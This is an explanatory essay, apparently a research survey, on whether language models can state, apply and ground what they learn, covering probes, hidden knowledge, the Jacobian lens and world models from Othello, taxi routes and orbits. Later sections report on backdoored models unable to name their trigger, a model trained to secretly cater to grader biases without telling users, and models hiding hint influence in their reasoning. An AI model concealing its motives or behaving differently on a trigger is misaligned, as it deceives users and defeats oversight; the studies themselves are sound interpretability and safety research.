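| Task | Wrong answers overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify examples (guessing gives 50% wrong) | 27.5% | 23.5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

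GPT-4o once correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people do not fail in this way. In their view, a definition is a good test for a person because nearly everyone who can define a concept correctly can also use it. This may be true of haikus, but the student with the past participles shows that it is not true of every concept. The case for a difference between models and people rests on striking examples of models' mistakes, and would be stronger if people had taken the same tests.

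### Working out the right choice and making another

The gap can also appear within a single reply. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 play a simple game. The model chooses among several coloured buttons with different average rewards, and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. A greedy player keeps pressing the best button found so far and may never discover a better one.

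A standard rule for avoiding this gives every button a score of the form

average reward so far + c √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far, n is how often the player has pressed this button, and c sets how much the player explores. The player then presses the button with the highest score. Suppose green has paid 0.6 on average over five presses, blue has paid 0.1 over five, and nobody has pressed orange. With c = 1, green scores about 1.28 and blue about 0.78. Orange comes first whatever its colour promises, because a button with no presses has an unlimited bonus.

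The researchers told the version with 27 billion weights to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button in 87 per cent of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 64 per cent.) In the example, the model would correctly work out that it should press orange, but then press green.

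The researchers trained smaller versions of the model by rewarding good results in the game, and with this practice the models explored more and earned more. The results only partly fit Anderson's theory. A small model that had practised for rewards still did poorly unless it wrote out its reasoning before each press, so practice had not made the written reasoning unnecessary. But a model that learned by copying an expert's presses, with no written reasoning, did about as well as the expert, so it acquired the skill without first stating the rule.

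The models in both studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so these percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Some evidence suggests that newer kinds of training close part of the gap. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to judge their own examples, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, did so only 1.5 per cent of the time. In a separate test, though, o3-mini wrote new questions and answers about a concept and then graded them wrongly about a third of the time. Leung and colleagues report that extended reasoning has reduced but not eliminated failures to keep track of prerequisites in long tasks.

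### Two kinds of knowledge, or one with uneven access?

Models' failures don't mostly fall along the line between stating things and doing them, though they should if models had a separate kind of knowledge for each. The models that contradicted themselves about their own examples were using the concept both times, once to produce an example and once to classify it. Mancoridis and colleagues also found that when a model had defined a concept correctly, classifying some examples correctly made it only modestly more likely to classify others correctly. Llama can count months forward from August but cannot do the same arithmetic in mathematical notation. In the reversal curse, a model can state a fact one way but not the other way round.

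These results fit better with a single kind of knowledge to which a model has uneven access. Training seems to connect what the model has learned to some uses and not others, and stating it is just one possible use. Human skills divide this way too, if Anderson is right, but people who can put a fact into words can usually use it in many other ways.

"Access" is not the right word for every case. When Claude describes carrying the 1, it is correctly describing a different method, which it presumably learned from different text, rather than failing to reach the method it used. A model's knowledge of how people add can therefore have little connection to its own ability to add. This supports Ryle to the extent that the ability doesn't depend on the statement.

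The distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge also holds between a model's text and its weights. Once a model has written "14" or "press orange" in its reply, every later step can read it and use it for any purpose. What the weights contain takes effect only when the right activations trigger it. Written reasoning helped Gemma. With ten buttons, the largest version tried about 65 per cent of them when it reasoned in writing, compared with 25 per cent when it did not. But Schmied and colleagues' main result shows that a model can write the right answer and still not act on it.

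To test whether knowing how and knowing facts are different kinds of knowledge in a model, researchers would have to teach it a new rule, so that they don't have to guess what it already knew. Suppose a museum in the invented town of Varn charges 4 crowns plus 3 for each room. Some training texts state this rule, and others only report prices, such as 13 crowns for three rooms. The researchers check that the model can state the rule and can also give the right price for five rooms, 19 crowns, which no text mentions. They then look for weights they can suppress to remove either ability, while checking that the model can still add and say what day the museum closes.

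| What suppression does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| One set of weights removes only the stated rule, a different set removes only the correct prices, and no set removes both | Two separate stores |
| The same set always removes both | One store that serves both uses |
| One set removes both, and other sets remove only one or the other | One store with separate routes to it |

Backup mechanisms could hide either a shared store or a separate one, so the researchers would need to suppress several sets at once, as with facts about the Eiffel Tower.

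A second version would directly test whether the model has information it cannot use. The researchers train one copy of the model only on the statement of Varn's rule. If it cannot give correct prices, they let it practise applying other museums' rules, which gives it no new information about Varn. If its prices for Varn then become correct, it already had the information and lacked only a way to use it. The researchers could test a copy trained only on prices in the same way, by letting it practise stating other museums' rules.

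Neither version would force Ryle or Stanley and Williamson to give up their views. If a single store served both uses, Ryle could say that applying its contents takes an ability the store doesn't supply. If there were two stores, Stanley and Williamson could say that the model knows the same fact twice, once in practical terms and once in words. Stalnaker's suggestion fits the experiments more easily, because it makes knowing Varn's rule a matter of how many things the model can do with the rule, of which stating it is only one.

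## Can a model state what it has learned?

When a language model states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it is stating something it has learned. It also applies what it has learned about word order in every English sentence it writes, whether or not it could explain the rules. Explicit knowledge seems to come in degrees between these two cases, since a model may state a fact only if the question is worded the right way, only once in many attempts, or never, even though researchers can find signs of the fact in its activations.

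### Two scales of explicitness

In 1990 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed that information is more explicit the less work a system has to do to get it into a usable form. This differs from the common picture of explicit information as words on a page. For a reader of English, a sentence in a guidebook makes the tower's location highly explicit. If the sentence were in cipher, it would contain the same information less explicitly, because the reader would have to decode it first.

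How hard it is to extract information from a model depends on who is extracting it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a million to the correct answer to a question. Someone who collects the model's answers will need about a million attempts, on average, to see it once. Someone who already suspects the answer can compute its probability in a single pass. A researcher with a probe might easily find the same information in the activations, although the layers that produce the model's words don't use it. Anyone making a claim about explicitness in Kirsh's sense therefore has to specify who can easily extract the information.

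Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed a different scale in 1999, based on how much of her own situation a person represents. Someone whose knowledge is fully explicit could say "I know that it is a fact that the tower is in Paris". She represents the tower's location, that this location is a fact, and that she knows it. People can represent the content without the rest. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain, can point to a light more accurately than chance while insisting that they see nothing. On Dienes and Perner's account, roughly, the light's position guides the patient's hand, but she does not represent it as a fact or as something she knows.

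A model could reach each of these levels separately.

- *Content.* The model writes "Paris" when a sentence about the tower calls for a city.
- *Fact.* After writing a story in which the tower stands in Berlin, it can say that the real tower is in Paris.
- *Attitude.* It says that it knows where the tower is rather than guessing, and says so because of the state it is in, not just because people usually sound sure about the Eiffel Tower.

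A model may do well on one scale and badly on the other. For example, it might produce "Paris" at once, which is the easiest kind of extraction, but have no way to tell whether it is guessing.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers who suspect that a model holds information it doesn't state usually start with a probe. One difficulty is that the model may never use the information a probe finds. A statistician might be able to work out which days were rainy from a bakery's till records, because fewer customers came in on those days, but the bakery doesn't use the records to find out about the weather.

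The other difficulty is that the probe may compute the answer itself. Suppose a model's activations represent the numbers 7 and 8 separately. A large enough probe could learn to multiply them, and its success would show only that the probe can multiply. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold. A linear probe cannot multiply two numbers but can still add them, so using one reduces the problem but does not remove it.

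John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested another control in 2019: training the same probe on arbitrary labels. Suppose each landmark appears in twenty sentences. The researchers toss a coin once for each landmark, label all its sentences accordingly, and hold some sentences back for testing. A probe can succeed on these labels only by memorising which landmark got which. If it scores 95 per cent on the landmarks' true countries and 90 per cent on the coin tosses, its success is little evidence about the model. If it scores 95 and 55 per cent, its success on the countries probably depended more on information in the activations. Researchers can also run the probe on a network with random weights to see how much the model's training contributed.

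None of these controls shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers still need an intervention to show that, and they need to compare its effect with that of a random change of equal size.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to ask whether models hold more facts than they express. They measure knowledge by how well a score based on the model ranks possible answers:

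K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

External scores use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score does.

One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The scores are for Gemma 2, a model with nine billion weights.

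| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked whether it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
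| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model would answer "BMW" about three-quarters of the time, but the probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones.

Gekhman and colleagues gave three models about 1,700 such questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. The probe was linear and was trained on other questions, so it could not have memorised the answers. It gave a higher K than any of the three external scores for every model and type of question. The average relative advantage was 40 per cent, equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7, and ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

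For 7.2 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct in any wording. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. In the middle column of the table, asking a model whether a proposed answer was true always worked better than using the probability that it would produce the answer. This suggests the same comparison, since people can recognise names they cannot recall.

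These results are good evidence that the activations contain more information than the answers show, at least in models with seven to nine billion weights. They are weaker evidence of knowledge, because the definition requires an internal score to beat every possible external score, and the researchers tried only three. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four types, while the external scores had no such training. Ranking answers also does not show that the model uses the information when it writes. Paul's account of instrumental knowledge requires a state that guides the model to the answer. A state that never leads Gemma to say "Volvo Buses" would fail this condition, unless agreeing with a suggestion counts as answering.

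### Problems with no solution

Llama 3.1 was asked how many licence plates have two different letters followed by two different digits if the two letters must be the same. No plate can meet these contradictory conditions, but the model multiplied out the choices and gave a number. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) looked for signs that models detect such flaws without mentioning them.

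The researchers took 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions that lacked necessary information or contained contradictions. They then trained two linear probes on the activations of each of seven models. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model treated it as solvable in its response. On the licence-plate problem, the knowledge probe correctly predicted that there was no solution, while the verbalization probe predicted that the model would proceed as if there were one.

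Each probe identifies a direction in activation space. The directions for the knowledge and verbalization probes were between about 50 and 75 degrees apart, so they were related but far from identical. When the researchers told Gemma 4 that a problem was very probably unsolvable, only the verbalization probe's classification changed in 55.2 per cent of cases, and only the knowledge probe's changed in 8.4 per cent.

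"Knowledge" is a strong word here, because the labels came from the problems rather than from anything the models did. A probe could predict solvability by detecting that a number is missing, even if the model had drawn no conclusion from that. The angle between the directions is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A useful one would be the angle between two probes trained on different halves of the same labels, since those would not agree perfectly either.

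Xiros and colleagues also pushed the activations along each direction. In two Qwen models, this made the models more likely to say that a problem had no solution. But the smaller Qwen also gave up on many solvable problems unless the researchers pushed only where the knowledge probe already indicated a flaw. In Gemma and Llama, the push changed the probe readings but not the answers. The probes could read the information in those two models, but the answers apparently didn't depend on it, at least not along the directions the probes had found.

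### Whatever the probabilities contain

*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's knowledge as explicit if the model can write the right answer with high probability within a fixed budget of computation. The model's implicit knowledge is everything an algorithm can work out, within a fixed budget, from the probabilities the model gives to texts.

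One such algorithm takes a statement s and compares how probable the model finds it after two different openings:

Δ(s) = ln P(s | "The following statement is true:") − ln P(s | "The following statement is false:")

If "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has a probability of 0.002 after the first opening and 0.0005 after the second, Δ is ln 4, or about 1.39. A positive Δ counts as "true". The method works even on a model that has only been pretrained, which may respond to a question by writing more questions. It also doesn't depend on how a program picks tokens from the probabilities.

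The definition seems too broad. An algorithm that contained its own table of capital cities could answer every question about capitals without using the model, yet its answers would count as the model's implicit knowledge. The same is true of a program that tries proofs until an exact checker accepts one. Probes have the same problem, and a similar control would help. Researchers could run the algorithm with an untrained model and credit the trained model only with the improvement. The fixed budget also helps by excluding very long searches, but it requires someone to choose a cut-off for what Kirsh treats as a matter of degree.

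The definition is also narrow in one respect. It excludes activations, so the probe's ranking of "Volvo Buses" would not count as implicit knowledge. Hongler and colleagues treat the probabilities as a source of implicit knowledge, while Gekhman and colleagues call them external. A psychologist would probably not use either classification, because both depend on what an experimenter can extract rather than on what the knowledge does for its possessor.

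### Describing a behaviour learned from examples

A model can sometimes describe behavior it was never taught to describe. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice decisions about money in which the chosen option was always the riskier one. The training examples didn't describe this pattern. When later asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself as liking risk. Another model, trained to write insecure code without mentioning that it was insecure, described its code as insecure when asked.

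In these experiments a model went from many examples to a general description, like a native speaker who states a correct rule of grammar without ever having studied one. However, some models had learned to behave differently when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and by default they could not say what the trigger was, though they could sometimes tell that their behaviour depended on one. This resembles the reversal curse, because training went from the trigger to the behaviour, while naming the trigger required going from the behaviour to the trigger.

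Choosing risky bets may have pushed these models towards the general character of a reckless person, and reckless people in books and forums both take risks and talk about taking them. This would explain the models' accurate descriptions of themselves more simply than the idea that they had examined their own behaviour. An arbitrary habit, such as preferring whichever option has an even number of letters, would make a better test because no familiar type of person has it.

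Models do worse at reporting what produced a particular answer, as Claude's mistaken account of how it adds has already shown. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects many such cases. In one experiment, researchers put an answer into the prompt as a hint. When the hint influenced the result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Models also sometimes correct their own mistakes without saying so. A model might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 and later use the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The two models in the hint experiment date from early 2025, and the paper cites a warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem. Still, a model's success at describing its habits is poor evidence that it can explain a particular answer.

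### Representations that a model can put into words

A model may be able to put only some of what it represents into words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to identify that part in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), using mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds for each token the pattern of activations that tends to make the model say that token, either now or later in the text.

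For layer ℓ, they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. J therefore describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects what the model is about to say or will say later. The average runs over 1,000 texts, which matters because almost any activation might happen to affect some word in one particular text. Multiplying a set of activations by J, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a list of words that those activations dispose the model to say.

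The lens can reveal words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time.

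The researchers chose these patterns for their effect on words, so the patterns should affect what a model says, but they account for a surprisingly large share of the effect. The researchers took the model's representation of a concept such as rugby, found by a different method, and split it into a part made of lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, swapping the lens part of one concept for another's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the much larger remainder.

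Much of what the model does takes place outside these patterns. In one experiment, researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". This changed its answers to questions about the passage. It identified the language as French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" also appeared in the lens during the continuation task, so reading a representation, even a verbalizable one, doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand.

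Something similar happened with grammar. When the next word in a passage had to be an adjective, the model supplied one, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the same passage, and it answered correctly. A native speaker who rejects "the keys is on the table" uses a rule she cannot name. The model likewise used a category without having it in a form it could name, until the question led it to put the category in that form.

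An ordinary fact such as the tower's location is harder to place. Gurnee and colleagues list simple recall of facts among the tasks that don't need the lens patterns. Yet when they suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each position across a wide band of layers, the model did much worse on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while its scores on a multiple-choice test hardly changed. Perhaps the model needs the patterns to produce an answer but not to choose one from a list, which would fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models recognise answers they do not produce.

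The lens covers only concepts with one-token names, which presumably excludes "Eiffel Tower", and it shows little in the first third of the layers. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain no verbalizable content or the lens fails to detect it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the patterns to the small part of a person's brain activity that they can describe and control. The longer paper takes no position on whether any of this involves experience.

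### Cannot say, or will not say

A model may fail to state something it has learned because the information isn't connected to its output, or because its training discourages the statement. Hongler and colleagues note that, after further training, a model may refuse to answer a question its earlier version could have answered. Several tests could distinguish the two cases.

| Test | If the model is unable to state it | If training discourages the statement |
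|---|---|---|
| Give the version from before the later training a text to complete | It fails too | It supplies the answer |
| Read the lens while someone asks about the subject | The relevant words are absent | The words appear, but the model doesn't write them |
| Train the model briefly to answer frankly on unrelated subjects | It still fails | It answers |
| Suppress whatever in the activations leads to refusals | It gives no answer or a wrong one | It answers |

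A model that other researchers had trained to hide something comes closest to a clear case. Its training taught it that the programs that grade models' answers have odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, and that it should cater to them without telling the user. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the top words in the lens even when the question was unrelated, such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without this training. The model evidently had the relevant concepts in a form it could put into words, but this doesn't establish that it could have stated the whole plan, because a list of words doesn't show how they fit together.

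The mathematical fabrications look more like a habit than an inability. The standard prompt told the models to solve the problem and give a final answer. When another prompt offered "unsolvable" as a possible answer, the models used it considerably more often. Some of what looks like concealment may therefore be compliance with the instructions. The Volvo case looks more like an inability, because nobody had an obvious reason to train Gemma to withhold information about a bus, and it gave wrong names instead of declining to answer. A simple check would be to ask the version of Gemma from before its later training.

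A refusal can also turn into an inability. If developers train a model for long enough not to make a statement, they may destroy the connection between the information and the words. Testing only the finished model would then not show that the failure began as a refusal, which is a good reason to keep earlier versions.

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words, however a model is trained. In experiments by Spangher and colleagues, models trained directly on people's judgements did better than written criteria, and giving the criteria more weight made a model lose some of the preferences that nobody had put into words. But the criteria came from other programs that studied the texts and judgements, so the experiment did not test whether the trained model could describe what it had learned. Researchers could test this by asking the trained model to write its own criteria and giving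 them to a second model that had never seen the judgements. The share of the trained model's advantage that the second model recovered would show how much of what the first had learned it could state.

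## Does a model know about the world or only about text?

A model that states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris may have learned about a tower and a city, or only which words go together. Paul writes that current models do not seem to have world models. If so, they have instrumental knowledge of Paris but little or no worldly knowledge of it. Experiments with board games, street maps and planets help test her claim, although most use small networks trained for the purpose.

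### Three things "its world" can mean

Suppose a model is helping someone plan a trip to Paris. "Its world" could mean the guidebooks and forum posts in its training text, the city they describe, or the booking site it is using. A model could imitate a guidebook's style perfectly and still put the Louvre on the wrong side of the Seine. It could also know the city well but lose track of the date it entered on the booking form.

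Writers do not always say which kind of knowledge they mean. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of more than 400 works, notes that "world model" has different meanings in different research communities. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes that whether a model understands language and whether this gives it an understanding of the world are separate questions, which need different evidence. Few people doubt that language models have learned a great deal about text, since pretraining rewards nothing else. The dispute is over whether they also know about the things the text describes, such as a city, and whether agents know about the environments they act in, such as a booking site.

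### A map with five stops

Yildirim and Paul require a world model to preserve the structure of what it represents. Take a tram line with five stops, numbered from west to east, where a tram can go one stop east or west but cannot run off either end. Suppose a system represents stop 1 by the number 10, stop 2 by 20 and so on, and adds 10 whenever the tram goes east. If the tram goes east from stop 2, it arrives at stop 3, whose number is 30, and the system also gets 30 by adding 10 to 20. If this works for every stop and every permitted move, the system's numbers preserve the structure of the line. Five unrelated patterns would also preserve it, as long as each time the tram moved, the system changed the pattern for the stop it left into the pattern for the stop it reached.

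A system can fail by recording the route instead of the place. A tram that starts at stop 1 can reach stop 2 by E or by E E W, so a system that stores only the letters has no single state for stop 2. A system can also fail by tracking only which moves are possible next. Stops 2, 3 and 4 all allow both directions, so they would share one state. Such a system could be right about the next move every time, but its state would not show that a tram can go east twice from stop 3 and only once from stop 4.

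Finding a matching structure is also not enough, because someone who can pair states with stops however they like can find some match in almost any complicated system. As with any probe, showing that the system uses the states requires intervening on them.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter much of the board.

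Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "E3". The network never saw a board, and nobody told it the rules or that E3 is next to E4. On new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Another network, whose training games never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, did nearly as well, so the first was not simply repeating games from its training.

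Probes recovered the board from the activations. A two-layer probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. However, linear probes misclassified at least a fifth of the squares, so the more powerful probe might have been computing part of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The network represents discs as "mine" and "yours", which swap every turn, rather than as black and white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

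Li and colleagues also changed the activations so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour. Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal. When they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, they found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked at least as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors, so the network was not recalling positions it had seen in training. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

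By Davies's standard, this is excellent evidence that the network has states for the squares and uses them. However, Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so it apparently used both the board and a shortcut.

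In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them recovered the layout of the board, so the result is not limited to one small network. But Othello is unusually easy to learn about from text, because a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a guidebook describes Paris only in part.

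### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, worked out the shortest routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. They wrote each route as a list of compass directions and trained a network to predict the next direction. The network then gave valid directions for nearly all new pairs of places, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. They trained another network on random routes through the same streets.

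Checking whether the next turn is legal is a weak test of whether a network has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move from more than 99 per cent of positions. They therefore propose two measures that test more than the next step.

- *Compression.* After two routes to the same place, the network should allow the same continuations. On the tram line, it should allow exactly the same moves after E as after E E W.
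- *Distinction.* After routes to different places, it should allow different continuations. A tram that has gone E E from stop 1 can go E E again, but one that has gone E E E cannot. Looking one move ahead would miss this, because both can go east once.

A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives each step a probability above 1 per cent. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to the destination.

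| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current junction | 91% | 99% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, share of differences found | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
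| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would include one. About a third of the routes failed, so one unexpected turn was apparently often enough to stop the network from completing a route, whereas a driver with a map would find another way.

The researchers also drew the map that best fitted the routes from the network trained on random wanderings. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional random errors do not explain these features, because when the researchers put such errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

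The compression score is strict. A pair of routes scores zero if the network allows even one continuation after one route that it rejects after the other, so a score of 0.10 does not mean that a tenth of the map is right. Training on shortest routes could also lead a network to reject legal but inefficient turns, because those routes show what efficient drivers do and only indirectly where the streets are. That doesn't explain the result for the network trained on random routes, which handled detours well but still scored only 0.50.

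These results are compatible with the ones on Othello. When Vafa and colleagues applied the same measures to the Othello networks, the one trained on random games did well and played almost perfectly through forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly and failed immediately. Good players and efficient drivers leave most of the possibilities unexplored, which may be why a network learns less about the board or the streets from a record of their choices. Text may have the same limitation, since much of what people write also records sensible choices.

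### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between the sun and the planet, which depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits would get from Kepler to Newton. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions in new ones almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further on a few of the true forces and asked it for the rest. A network that had learned something equivalent to Newton's law should need only a few examples, but its forces were poor. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted its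 answers, they found a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

in which distance plays no part at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a program that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the fault did not lie in the search for formulas.

They tested Othello networks similarly. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, retrained a network on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. When they retrained a network to output the board, the board it produced often had some discs wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. The network resembles the tram system that works out only which directions are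 open.

Li and colleagues showed that a network's activations represent the board and that this representation affects its choice of moves. Vafa and colleagues later found that a network mostly did not use the board when learning something new. Both findings can be true because a network may represent the board for one purpose without being able to use it readily for another.

The failure with the planets also depended on how the researchers presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so before training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used plain numbers instead and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. When their network could use 100 earlier positions, probes could read off the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1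 is a perfect fit), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two positions, probes could read off the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well.

The result with two positions is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

and acceleration is force divided by mass. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the next one well without working out something close to the force. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary transformer can learn Newton's force when its training leaves little alternative. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not intervene, so they have not shown that the network uses the force in its predictions.

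The network that represented ellipses made better long-range predictions, and an ellipse correctly describes an orbit. Such a network has learned something about the planet's path, not just about numbers in a list. It still lacks the knowledge that Newton's law adds, such as what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy.

### Language models and agents

Large language models learn about many domains at once, and researchers seldom have a complete description of those domains to compare the models with. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that a rough map of the world appears when a probe projects a language model's representations onto a plane. A probe alone cannot show that the model uses this map.

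Vafa and colleagues applied their measures to language models with a seating puzzle involving three people and three seats. The statements "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" leave the same arrangements possible, because both put A in the middle and B and C at the ends. A model should therefore accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. It evidently reached the right answers without consistently tracking which arrangements were still possible. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

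*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports evidence that is more favourable in one respect. Researchers gave a language model records of an agent's actions and what it observed after each, from seven simulated environments, with the environments' names, descriptions and rewards removed. The model worked out the structure of all seven, including the fact that the agent could see only part of its surroundings. But most of these are standard test environments, so the model may have recognised some of them from its training text.

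The same work shows that a correct world model doesn't guarantee success. In a maze called Four Rooms, agents acted on exactly correct descriptions of the maze but earned an average of 0.049, when the best possible result was 0.639, because they were poor at keeping track of where they were and planning ahead.

*World Agent* (2026) tested eight models on a longer task, keeping a simulated world running that someone else had built. Each model had to turn the events of a story into changes in the recorded state of the world, putting causes before effects and avoiding conflicts between simultaneous events. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. Some of what looks like an agent's understanding of its surroundings may therefore come from records outside the model.

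Success at a task is also a poor measure of how much an agent has learned about its environment. An agent might book the right ticket without learning that the site sells others. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) therefore gives agents both a task and a quiz about the environment, and scores them separately.

### What experience adds

Even a perfect match in structure doesn't determine what a system's states represent. The numbers 10 to 50 fit the five tram stops, but they would fit a five-setting heater equally well if E turned it up and W turned it down. One answer is that the numbers represent tram stops because the system learned them from records of trams, much as the child in Lima learned about the Eiffel Tower from descriptions.

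Critics quoted in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* do not think this is enough for a model trained only on text. In their view, meaning is a relation between words and what people use them to communicate, and text contains only the words. The child in Lima can connect the word "tower" to towers she has seen, while a text-trained model can connect it only to other words.

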